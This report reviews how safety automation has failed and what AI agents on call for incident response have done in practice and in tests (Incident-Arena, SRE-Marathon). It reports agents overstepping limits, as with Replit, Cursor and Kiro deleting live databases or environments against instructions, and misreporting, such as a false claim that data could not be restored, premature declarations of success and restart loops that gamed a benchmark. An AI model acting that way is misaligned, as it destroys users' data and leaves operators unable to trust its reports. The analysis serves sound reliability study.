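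The AWS outage of October 2025 began with similarly narrow software. AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updated DynamoDB's addresses, in separate locations, so that one could fail safely. According to AWS, the program checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but only once, at the start, so a copy that was running late could overwrite a newer list. All three copies depended on the same record of which list was in use. Deleting that list corrupted the record and blocked every copy, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

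Hours later, another automatic safeguard removed healthy machines. AWS checks the machines that distribute customers' traffic and removes unhealthy ones from service. During the recovery, new machines went into service before receiving their network settings, so they could fail the check even though they were working. The results flipped between healthy and unhealthy, which overloaded the checking system and led it to remove whole groups of machines. Some applications were left with too few machines to carry their load. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 AM and turned off automatic removal at 9:36 AM, which brought the healthy machines back.

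A third safeguard, in AWS's data analysis service Redshift, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. Replacing a faulty machine is normally safe, but the same outage had stopped AWS from starting new ones. The replacements stalled partway, and some customers could not query their data until 4:05 the next morning, almost 14 hours after the main recovery.

### Comparing the seven cases

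| Case | Task | Sensing | Known safe action | Testing | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | Shut down the reactor | Several sensors that must agree | Insert the rods | Regular checks throughout operation | Easy to start by hand, hard to stop |
| Auto GCAS | Avoid the ground | Switches off if readings are doubtful | Level the wings and climb | 1,670 automatic recoveries | Paddle on the stick |
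| TCAS at Überlingen | Separate aircraft vertically | Good on positions, no data on the controller's orders | Climb or descend, if both crews obey | Well developed, but with conflicting manuals | Pilots could simply ignore it |
| MCAS | Push the nose down | One sensor at a time | None if the reading was false | Left out some of the alarms crews would face | Two switches, useful only if early |
| Air France 447 | Fly the whole cruise | Several speed sensors, all open to icing | Hold a steady attitude and power, left to the crew | Little crew practice at high altitude | Complete and sudden |
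| Knight Capital | Split and send orders | No link to the count of completed trades | Disconnect, but no procedure for it | Old code not retested | No planned way to halt it |
| AWS, DynamoDB | Update addresses | A check that went out of date | None built in for an empty record | Missed a rare clash of timing | Manual repair after diagnosis |

MCAS, Knight's software and the AWS updater all had narrow tasks, yet all three did great damage. A narrow task helps mainly because it makes thorough testing possible. The FAA VAIL Project argues that the work of checking a safety system grows exponentially with its complexity, and so recommends giving each system one function. But engineers still have to test each system against false readings and unusual timing. Boeing, Knight and AWS all missed the conditions that led to the damage.

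How each system checks its information separates the cases better. The reactor's sensors have to agree, and Auto GCAS switches off if it cannot verify its readings. MCAS and Knight's software kept acting while contradictory evidence was available elsewhere in the same system. Extra sensors do not help if one cause can disable them all, as ice did on Flight 447.

Having a known safe action matters at least as much. Inserting control rods rarely makes a reactor more dangerous, so a false alarm is tolerable. Pushing an aircraft's nose down is safe only when the nose is too high, and the broken sensor wrongly indicated that it was. Rolling back Knight's software was safe only if the old version worked properly. An action deserves more trust if it is harmless even when the diagnosis is wrong.

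An override helps when the person has better information than the automation and enough time to use it, so making overrides easier is not always better. At Überlingen, a crew was free to ignore the automation, did so, and flew into a collision. The crew of the Lion Air flight needed to override the automation but did not find a way to do it. The F-16's paddle is a good compromise because the pilot can use it with one deliberate movement, without first diagnosing the problem.

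Seven cases are too few to tell how much each condition contributes, especially since several conditions usually went wrong in the same case. MCAS would probably have been much less dangerous with two sensors, a limit of one activation, or pilots who knew about it.

### How far this applies to AI agents

An AI agent could have helped with some of these failures because it can read more varied evidence than fixed software, which finds only the conflicts its designers anticipated. Knight's emails arrived during the hour and a half or so before the market opened, and each one named the old code. An agent assigned to read such messages could have connected them with the new release and called an engineer.

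*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, an essay by the reliability engineer Hochstein (2026), acknowledges that agents are complex enough, in principle, to deal with incidents that no runbook covers. It cites Ashby's law, the control theory principle that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. But agents' complexity also makes it harder for people to predict what they will do.

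Hochstein expects agents to fix many routine problems, but he worries about a complex incident in which an agent tries to repair the system, makes it worse and keeps trying. People would then join late and have to understand both the original failure and everything the agent had done since. They might also have to fight the agent for control of the system. Lion Air's captain was in a similar position, except that MCAS repeated the same movement each time. An agent could respond differently to each correction, which would make the pattern harder to recognise. Hochstein also cites incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents pursued their goals by exploiting unknown security flaws. He argues that a human colleague who did that would seem unreasonable, so experience of working with people is a poor guide to what an agent may try.

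The testing used for earlier automation is also harder to apply to AI agents. If 1,670 recoveries all succeed, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate under similar conditions is below about 0.2%. But if an agent can face 20 kinds of failure and choose among 20 actions, there are 400 combinations, and 1,670 tests would cover each about four times. Four successes in a row for one combination show only that its failure rate is probably below 53%.

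That calculation is too pessimistic if success in one combination predicts success in others, as it often will. It is too optimistic for agents that write their own commands, because they are not limited to a list of 20 actions. Companies also frequently replace the models behind their agents, whereas the F-16's manoeuvre stays the same. Tests by Tian and colleagues suggest that an agent's good record may not predict how it will perform after its model is replaced.

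The evidence from older automation therefore most strongly supports letting agents choose from a few tested actions that are safe even if the diagnosis is wrong. Throttling traffic or pausing a release is closer to a reactor trip than inventing a repair is. An agent can also consider more evidence than older automation could, which can improve the decision about when to take such an action. The seven cases give little reason to trust repairs that an agent devises itself.

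### The successes that nobody investigates

These cases show how automation can fail, but not how often it does. Governments investigate crashes and companies publish accounts of large outages, but hardly anyone writes a report when software corrects an address before customers notice. AWS's services automatically maintain hundreds of thousands of address records, more than people could keep up to date by hand. Likewise, the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed millions of computers, is far better known than the attacks the software had stopped.

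This selection makes automation look worse than it is. If a system handled 10,000 emergencies well and made four worse, a reader of accident reports would know only about the four. AWS's decisions are some evidence that automation has benefits these reports miss. On the afternoon of the outage, AWS turned the automatic removal of unhealthy machines back on and planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer (a system that shares traffic among machines) could remove.

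Published successes are also biased, since manufacturers have reason to count them, and it is hard to know what would have happened without the machine. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents in which ground-avoidance software acted on F-22 fighters. The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with saving all three aircraft, but Lockheed Martin counts only one as a definite save.

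Comparing accident rates avoids arguments about individual rescues. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s fitted with Auto GCAS had no crashes of the kind it is designed to prevent in more than eight years. This is stronger evidence than a list of saves, though a full comparison would also need the hours flown with and without the system. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be comparing the harm from all incidents before and after its introduction, including those it did not act on.

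If people act quickly enough, an automation failure can go unnoticed even when the record is complete. Three days before the breakers failed at Salem, they had also failed to respond to an automatic signal. Nobody noticed, because an operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment and the plant shut down normally.

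## What have organisations reported since putting AI agents on call?

Little has been published about AI agents on call, and most of it comes from companies that sell AI agents, including Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Their engineers describe agents that investigate quickly and mostly leave the decision to a person. In the three best-known accidents, agents with permission to change production deleted live systems or data, and at least two of these accidents happened during ordinary work.

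### Google's first responder

Google built its incident agent, AI Operator, to respond first when an alert fires. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the agent starts several investigations in parallel, tests possible causes against logs and the live system's state, and can start further agents to look more closely. It uses material engineers have prepared for that kind of incident, such as output from ordinary diagnostic software, instructions for a particular mitigation, or examples of how experts investigated similar cases. The on-call engineer can follow its reasoning on a screen, comment on any step and redirect it.

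Once the agent settles on a cause, it chooses a mitigation and submits it to Google's safety gate. It then acts alone in minor incidents and waits for an engineer's approval in critical operations. Google's engineers do not define "minor", but they want agents to take over routine, predictable incidents, such as a local shortage of capacity or a familiar, short-lived task failure.

If the alarm persists after a set time, AI Operator investigates again and chooses another mitigation. Google requires rate limits and automatic cut-offs to prevent the kind of runaway loop Hochstein worries about, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give a maximum number of attempts.

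If the agent cannot find the cause, or the situation falls outside its safe limits, it immediately calls an engineer and posts its full investigation to Google's incident page. A good handover limits the harm when the agent fails. In the earlier example, if the agent's notes cut the person's delay from 20 minutes to 10, the break-even success rate for a harmless action would fall from 36% to 22%.

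AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how many of these it resolved, how often it acted without approval, or how often it made an incident worse. Google does measure the agent's quality with nightly automated tests, which compare its answers on recent incidents with answers that experts have checked. A proposed rollback counts as correct only if it names the right program and version. A second AI model grades the agent's reasoning. After one failed investigation, this model wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

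The way Google collects its reference answers may make the agent look better than it is. When an engineer declares an incident over, software suggests which mitigation ended it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves tedious work, but a tired engineer may accept a plausible wrong answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would then make the reference answers resemble a machine's guesses more closely.

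To interpret any success rate fairly, readers would also need to know which incidents reach the agent. Malesevic and Heiser explain that Google sees no need to replace ordinary automation that already works, so agents may get a harder mix of incidents than the full list of alerts.

### Faster diagnosis and the case for autonomy

Google has published two figures for how much AI shortens incidents, both from tools that help people diagnose them. The first tool gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and steps for checking it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it cut the average time to mitigate by 10%. Google measured this in an A/B test, which compares incidents handled with and without the tool, so the tool probably caused the improvement.

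The second tool builds a dashboard for each incident. Engineers normally search through many fixed dashboards for the few graphs that matter. The tool can run more than a hundred automatic checks, written by different product teams, and show the most relevant evidence in one place. Google reports that the average time to mitigate fell by roughly 44% for the incidents the tool supports, but does not describe the comparison behind this figure. Teams may well have written checks for the failures they understood best, in which case the gain on unfamiliar failures would be smaller.

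Neither figure measures what happens when an agent acts alone. If anything, they weaken the case for letting it act first, because that saves less time when the person is faster. Suppose the better dashboards let the person in the earlier example fix the outage in about 22 minutes instead of 40. A successful agent would then save only 17 minutes, while a failed attempt would still waste 20. The break-even success rate for a harmless action would rise from 36% to 53%. With the 10% improvement, it would rise only to 39%.

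An organisation considering autonomous agents should therefore compare them with engineers who have good AI tools, because comparing them with engineers who search dashboards by hand would overstate what autonomy adds. The comparison changes at night, when the engineer's 22 minutes may not start until they have answered a phone call and found a laptop.

### A diagnosis by 2:46 AM

The team that runs the service behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, also uses Kiro to triage alarms, which means working out whether an alarm is real, what has broken and who is affected. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because an AI model's responses were stalling halfway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with links to the data behind each claim. Somarouthu writes that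 a person would not yet have begun to investigate at that hour.

After the 13 minutes, the agent had ruled out several explanations and left two, a software bug and a problem with adding capacity. The on-call engineer then read the evidence and chose whether to escalate or fix the bug. Customers could still have been waiting for their responses when the engineer took over.

In another case, the agent did work that an engineer would probably have skipped. Errors on a new model looked like a shortage of capacity across the whole service. The agent matched every error to the record of where its request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two groups of servers. The other groups had no errors. Following this up exposed a hidden bug in software the service depended on. Somarouthu concedes that an engineer could have done the same analysis, but says not on a weekend night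 in the middle of an incident.

Amazon's team tightly restricts what the agent can do. Almost all of its calls to software tools (96.9%) only read information. Its credentials for AWS accounts are read-only, so it cannot restart or delete anything there. It has begun to draft code fixes and changes to alarm thresholds, but a person must review each one. When the evidence is ambiguous, the system queries models from three companies and collects more evidence if their answers differ.

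The agent also relies heavily on human preparation. Engineers and the agent have built up 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation, and the agent opens only the one that fits the alarm. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session, so a bad lesson can spread too. Somarouthu admits that the part of the system that captures lessons once accepted whatever text was pending.

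Somarouthu does not report how many of the diagnoses were right. Speed means little without that figure, because a wrong diagnosis can mislead a team, as happened in Google's speaker outage.

### Why Anthropic's engineers still carry the pager

Alex Palcuie is one of the engineers who keep Anthropic's AI model, Claude, running. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026, he considered whether Claude now fixes Anthropic's incidents and answered, "It's a no." If it did, he said, Anthropic might not need to hire so many reliability engineers. He had little reason to play down his employer's product, so his account of its weaknesses is more persuasive than most.

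Palcuie splits incident response into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. He considers Claude better than any person at observing. On New Year's Eve 2025, when errors were rising on one of Anthropic's models, he asked Claude to investigate. Claude traced the errors to a fault in the image-processing code, then noticed that the failing requests it examined each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period with the same email pattern, and the other 3,800 had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that the errors were a side effect. Palcuie said he would otherwise have filed a bug report and not disturbed the colleagues who handle account abuse during their holiday.

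In a second case, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training used Claude to examine the logs of some crashing servers. Claude found the file and line where the program was failing before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the same logs.

Claude did much worse at explaining another failure, which happens often at Anthropic. When a language model writes a response, it saves its intermediate calculations in a cache so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for each new word. If the cache breaks, the servers reprocess many conversations at once, and a graph shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Every time Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. The broken cache had caused the extra requests, and the remedy was to repair it.

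Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's standing instructions helped with that failure, but he expected Claude to keep confusing correlation with cause in others. He warned that a new engineer would believe the explanation at once. The agents in the tests by Clark and colleagues made a similar mistake when they took the first plausible anomaly for the failure.

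The harm from such a mistake depends on the action that follows. Adding servers to a system with a broken cache wastes time and money, but it may absorb some of the extra work. Deleting something on equally weak evidence could be a disaster. Palcuie hopes that models will take over standard mitigations such as rollbacks. If a rollback is easy, he recommends trying it and checking whether the errors fall, even before anyone is sure of the cause.

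Palcuie's team has had its most straightforward success with handover notes, which Claude condenses from hundreds of chat messages into a paragraph with links. Claude also drafts readable postmortems, but it names a single root cause too quickly, so the team tells it to mark uncertain passages for a person to resolve. Palcuie worries that engineers will lose their skills if agents handle the easier incidents. He expected models to keep improving quickly, so his "no" from early 2026 may not hold for later models.

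### What vendors announced in December 2026

By the time AWS held re:Invent, from 30 November to 4 December 2026, agents for incident response were an established product. *The re:Invent 2026 Attendee Guide* (Bhat, 2026) has a long list of sessions on agents that do reliability work, including incident response and disaster recovery. AWS already sold one such agent, called DevOps Agent. Stephan and Kreuzberger, in *AI-driven software delivery with Kiro, AWS DevOps Agent and Bluebox by Dynatrace*, write that it investigates incidents and proposes mitigations, leaving someone else to act.

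AWS has published a recipe that automatically passes DevOps Agent's plan to another agent, Kiro, which works unattended with advance permission to write files and run commands. How safe this is depends on where the customer runs Kiro and who reviews the result before it reaches production.

AWS's own announcements at the conference focused more on preventing mistakes. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports on Greenlight, a service in preview that uses mathematical proof to check that agents stay within their owners' rules. He writes that most businesses still have people review an agent's critical decisions, and that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation. If he is right, few companies have much experience with agents acting alone in serious incidents.

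AWS also introduced Project Code Confidence, which combines language models with mathematical proof to find rare bugs before they cause an outage. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS will use it on DynamoDB, among other services. Ordinary tests often miss the kind of flaw that caused DynamoDB's outage in October 2025.

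NeuBird AI, which sells reliability agents, made the boldest claim at the conference. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the company's new product makes an agent the incident commander and calls people in when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president said that one very large technology company used to need a week to install a security patch, and that an agent could do it in seconds, subject to the customer's approvals. A person can hardly review a patch in seconds, so that speed is realistic only if the customer has approved the work in advance. The interview was published by a paid media partner of the conference and included no success rate. Google still asks for approval before critical operations, even after thousands of incidents.

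### The Kiro outage and the argument over blame

Kiro, the tool that Somarouthu's team trusts with read-only access, had been involved in an outage eight months earlier. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers allowed Kiro to change a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* gives this account, citing four people familiar with the matter. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China.

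Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it. AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but no second person approved this one. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Neither side has described how AWS restored the service.

Amazon published a reply the day after the report. The company blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It called the interruption brief and said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It did not deny that Kiro had chosen the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

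The permissions made the deletion possible, but it happened because Kiro chose it, so Amazon and its critics are partly answering different questions. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but one who understood that customers were using it would probably have looked for another fix. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require comparing how often people and agents make harmful changes when they have the same access and similar tasks, and Amazon has published no such comparison.

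Employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. One senior employee described both outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon told the newspaper that the Q Developer incident had not affected any customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false".

The argument resumed in March 2026, after a series of outages in Amazon's online shop. A briefing note for a meeting of engineers listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that the note no longer mentioned AI by the time of the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. These outages are less direct evidence about AI agents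 in emergencies, because changing a system with AI's help is different from having an agent respond to an alarm.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose agents write and run software for their users. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked when queries came back empty. Replit had let the agent work directly on the live database, so Lemkin's instruction was the database's main protection.

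The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, its false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Lemkin blamed both the agent and Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, said that such a deletion should never have been possible, and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

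PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do so, it searched for a password-like token and found one in an unrelated file.

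Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed production data to be deleted. The agent assumed that its command would affect only the test system, but it deleted the production data in nine seconds. Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

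Railway later recovered everything, Abdelwahab reports in the company's own account. Customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's website, but deletions made by software took effect immediately. Railway now allows 48 hours for both.

Anyone who sent the wrong command, with or without an AI agent, could have lost their data through the same flaw. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour period does not cover deletions by software.

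Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work, and Railway for its tokens, its backups and its lack of a confirmation step. Tom's Hardware reads Railway's account as an admission of some responsibility. Abdelwahab points out that the agent had bypassed safeguards Railway had already built. PocketOS had also left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, although Railway had given no warning of how powerful the token was.

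Crane emphasises the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model that has to explain a past action produces a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the action. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked. The record of commands is more reliable, and in the PocketOS case it shows a serious failure. Despite instructions against destructive commands, the agent searched for a token and used it to delete something that nobody had asked it to delete.

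### What routine accidents suggest about emergencies

The Replit and PocketOS agents created emergencies by deleting the databases during ordinary development work. The Amazon case is less clear because the senior employee said that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue", which could mean anything from a minor bug to a live fault. None of the three is a confirmed example of an agent making an existing emergency worse.

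These accidents are still relevant to emergencies because the agents behaved as if they were responding to a fault. When they met an obstacle, such as a failed login or an empty result, they tried to remove it. Such obstacles are common during outages. In the AWS outage of October 2025, expired credentials led Redshift's software to replace machines that it should have left alone. An agent on call would encounter more misleading signs than a coding agent does in routine work, and nobody might have time to check its work.

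In some ways, it may be safer for an agent to act during an emergency. Engineers are already watching the system, so they may notice a bad change within minutes, and restarting a service that is already down does less damage. Neither advantage helps much if the agent deletes data the engineers need for recovery.

The three accidents are strong evidence against giving agents a free choice of actions with an engineer's full access, but much weaker evidence against letting them take actions from a short list. In all three, the agent chose its own remedy and had enough access to carry it out. None of the deletions was a broad, prepared mitigation of the kind Mace recommends, such as moving traffic or adding capacity. An agent limited to those actions could still have acted at the wrong time, but it could not have deleted PocketOS's database.

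In the break-even model, the accidents help an organisation estimate W, the damage from a failed action, and show how much W depends on the surrounding system. The same deletion would have been an inconvenience if the agent had used Railway's website, because PocketOS would have had 48 hours to reverse it. The accidents are almost no help in estimating p, the probability of success.

### Successes and failures without a total

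Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of attempts. Some failures are public, but there is almost no public data on attempts because, as with older automation, routine successes rarely get reported. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry for the Kiro outage that includes both the critical coverage and Amazon's reply.

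We can't calculate how often agents cause disasters without knowing how many actions they have taken in production. Three disasters in 10,000 actions would be about one in 3,300, while three in 10 million would be about one in 3.3 million. Companies have surely also kept some accidents to themselves, so three is a minimum.

The companies' own figures do not fill the gap. Google's count of thousands of incidents does not separate those in which AI Operator acted alone from those in which it needed approval. Nearly all the tool calls by the Kiro team's agent only read information, so even a perfect record would show little about how safely the agent could change production systems. Most of the success figures also come from the tools' makers, who choose which results to publish.

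A useful report would state how many incidents an agent received, how many actions it took without approval, how many of those actions stopped the harm and how many added to it. It would list familiar and unfamiliar incidents separately. Google could probably produce much of this already, since it stores a record of every AI Operator run.

Organisations that still require engineers to approve an agent's proposals can collect some of the evidence without the risk of letting it act alone. Each proposal an engineer rejects is a possible failure that did no damage. If engineers record their reasons for rejecting proposals, and somebody later checks a sample of the ones they accepted, the organisation can estimate how the agent would have performed without approval. The sample is needed because engineers may approve bad proposals, especially at night.

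## How well do AI agents repair live systems in tests?

Companies rarely publish how often their agents fail, but researchers can measure this by breaking test systems on purpose. In tests published in 2026, the best agents repaired between 64% and 79% of software incidents when incidents came one at a time. They did far worse when many faults overlapped, and they were well behind human experts in a test on databases.

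### How a repair test works

*Incident-Arena*, released in October 2026, tests agents on complete applications serving simulated users. Its 20 tasks use a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, an online shop and a suite of business software. The chat system has 35 separately running parts. In each trial, the researchers introduce a fault into the running application, such as too low a limit on one service's database connections, and give the agent a short description of the problem.

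The agent has an hour to repair the system. It can read logs and measurements but can change only certain parts of the system. After it finishes, the simulated traffic continues for three minutes while software measures how many requests succeed and how quickly. The software also checks for side effects, restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to see whether the fix lasts, and checks that protected data is intact and the agent stayed within the task's scope. A trial counts as a pass only if every check succeeds.

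Without the extra checks, an agent could score well by hiding a problem. For instance, emptying a queue of unprocessed messages clears the backlog but loses the messages. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an older test, agents could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by restarting programs in a loop until the alert cleared. *Incident-Arena* also tested its checks by running every task with a known solution, which passed, and with an agent that did nothing, which failed.

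### The right fix is often not enough

The researchers ran 3,000 trials with ten AI models, and the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged across reasoning settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, while the weakest models passed about 26%. In the earlier break-even example, the best of these rates would justify a harmless action, but not one that could do $500,000 of damage while trying to fix a low-cost outage.

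Finding the fix was often the easy part. Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of the trials with a usable record, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, yet only 59% of those trials passed. (When the agent missed any of the actions, 5.5% passed.)

In about half of the 672 trials that failed despite a full fix, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Some agents stopped while a backlog was still draining or a restart was in progress. More often, the agent did not clean up damage the fault had left, such as duplicate records. Most of the recovery from the October 2025 AWS outage was also this kind of work, done after engineers had fixed the original problem.

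In nearly all the other failures after a full fix, the agent broke a safety rule, often by spoiling its own repair. In 145 trials, it moved scheduled database maintenance to another unsafe time. In 38, it corrected the limit on database connections but later raised it too high.

When an agent finished within two minutes of its last correct action, the trial passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% when it carried on for ten minutes or more. Agents that changed nothing further after the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made more changes. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared fast and slow finishes within the same task, so harder tasks do not explain it. Cause and effect may still be partly reversed, because an agent that sees errors continuing has a reason to keep working. The researchers advise testing the repair under load and then leaving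 it alone.

Agents can also report a repair as successful after too weak a test. In one experiment, a hidden process brought the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 trials, each time because a test write to the database had gone through in the second before the fault returned. Google's incident agent checks a second time after a delay, which should catch this kind of mistake.

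In roughly two fifths of all failed trials, the agent made a repair that failed after a restart or when the trigger recurred. In a similar share, the agent declared success while the service was still performing badly. In nearly a quarter, the agent changed something the task did not permit, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. The agents could not see the checks, so an engineer might have considered some of those changes reasonable.

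Agents also tended to stop after fixing one fault when a task had two or three. On these tasks, they carried out only part of the solution in 595 trials. They declared the job complete in 549 of those trials and passed 15.

More reasoning helped only a little. Eight of the models have five reasoning settings, and from the lowest to the highest, their average pass rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8% while the cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. With so few tasks, the true effect could range from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 14. Choosing a newer model made a bigger difference. Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of trials, 18 points fewer than the newer Opus 5.5, which also costs less per word.

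### An agent's average and its strengths

The average pass rate is a poor guide to what any one agent can do. GPT-6 Astra repaired three of the 20 faults in all 15 attempts and four others in none. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired one of those four in 13 of 15 attempts. That fault slowed message sending and then the storage behind it.

*Incident-Arena* estimates that Astra has a 33% chance of repairing the same fault five times in a row, averaged over the 20 tasks. The chance would be only about 7% if Astra's 59% success rate applied equally to every fault, but it repairs some faults very dependably and others almost never. An organisation could therefore get much better results than the average by letting an agent act alone only on kinds of fault that it has repaired many times in tests. That would not help in an unfamiliar emergency, because the agent would have no such test record.

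These figures are imprecise. Each model had only three attempts at each task and reasoning setting, and 13 of the 20 tasks use the chat system. The 95% interval for Astra's average is 43% to 74%, so its lead over Opus 5.5 could be due to the choice of tasks.

### Sixty faults in an hour

An agent in *Incident-Arena* starts with a known incident and can focus on it. In SRE-Marathon, a September 2026 test by Tian and colleagues, an agent monitors a stream of alerts while about 60 faults arrive at an increasing rate over an hour. Many of the faults come from plausible code or configuration changes that passed the usual tests before release. The agent runs every two minutes for up to 110 seconds and has to work out which alerts are related, what caused them and what to do.

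The score gives each fault up to one point, in three steps:

**Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average of (a + ab + abc)/3**

Here a is 1 if the agent links an alert to the right fault, b is 1 if it names the failing service and the cause, and c is 1 if it repairs the fault in time. Each is otherwise 0. Multiplying them means a diagnosis counts only if the agent has linked the alerts, and a repair counts only if it has done both. If the agent ever attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected password, d is 1 and the whole score is halved.

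Suppose there are four faults. The agent handles one completely (1 point), links the alerts for another but misdiagnoses it (⅓ point), and misses the other two. The average is ⅓, so the score is 33.3. If the agent had also tried to read a password, the score would be 16.7.

An agent that diagnosed every fault and repaired none would score 67, so the scores are a poor measure of repair. The agent with the best score, 41.3, repaired only 1.7% of the faults. It grouped the alerts with ordinary rules and called an AI model once per turn to diagnose and plan. A scripted runbook with no AI looked up each alert in a fixed table, then restarted the service, rolled it back or added capacity. It scored 33.5, higher than 17 of the 18 combinations of agent and model. It repaired 2.4% of the faults, and no agent repaired more.

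Users had 11% more failed or slow requests with the script than with no intervention, and some of the agents also left users worse off. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because the researchers had few runs without an agent for comparison. For example, one agent that never changed anything appeared to reduce the harm by 7%. Another appeared to increase it by 24% on one model, although it took only five actions in three runs.

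The test is deliberately harsher than real operations, so its repair rates are too low to use as a forecast. Tian and colleagues used only low-cost models, with a budget of less than $8 a run. They also removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes and gave no credit for later repairs. Even the fastest agent's few successful repairs took a median of nearly seven minutes. In one run, Claude Code identified the service with a bad release, tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the test's safety rules blocked, and reached the correct rollback two minutes before the fault was due to disappear. A real fault would have remained, and the rollback might have fixed it.

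In the same test's shorter runs, the faults stayed until the end. A basic agent using Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the long runs. The share of faults for which it linked the alerts fell much less, from 80% to 69%. Overlap between faults may not explain the whole decline, but the result is a reason for caution about leaving an agent alone in a large outage, when many things fail together.

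### From diagnosis to repair

The highest repair rate comes from the test by Clark and colleagues, released in May 2026. Stratus, the agent built for reliability work, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had half an hour. It mitigated 78.5% of 90 problems, most of which have a single fault, in runs without unrelated disturbances, and 61.1% in runs with them. A repair passes if the fault is gone and the system is healthy at the end. The test does not include *Incident-Arena*'s restart or its limits on what the agent may change, so 78.5% could be a weaker result than the 64.3% in *Incident-Arena*.

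Clark and colleagues also found that agents mitigated the failure in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis, and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. After a wrong diagnosis, agents sometimes succeeded by applying a remedy that usually works for the symptom, and sometimes by detecting that the failure was continuing and trying something else. Stratus averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. The successes after wrong diagnoses support the view that mitigation needs less understanding than repair, provided a wrong attempt does little damage.

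Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested the choice of remedy separately from diagnosis. They recorded 302 incidents in a demonstration online shop and asked AI models to use the records to name the failing service, identify the type of fault and choose one of seven actions, such as restarting a service, increasing its memory or rolling back a setting. The strongest models, which could also look up relevant examples, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid action in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when they identified both the service and the fault type correctly, 39.5% to 62.0% of their actions were invalid.

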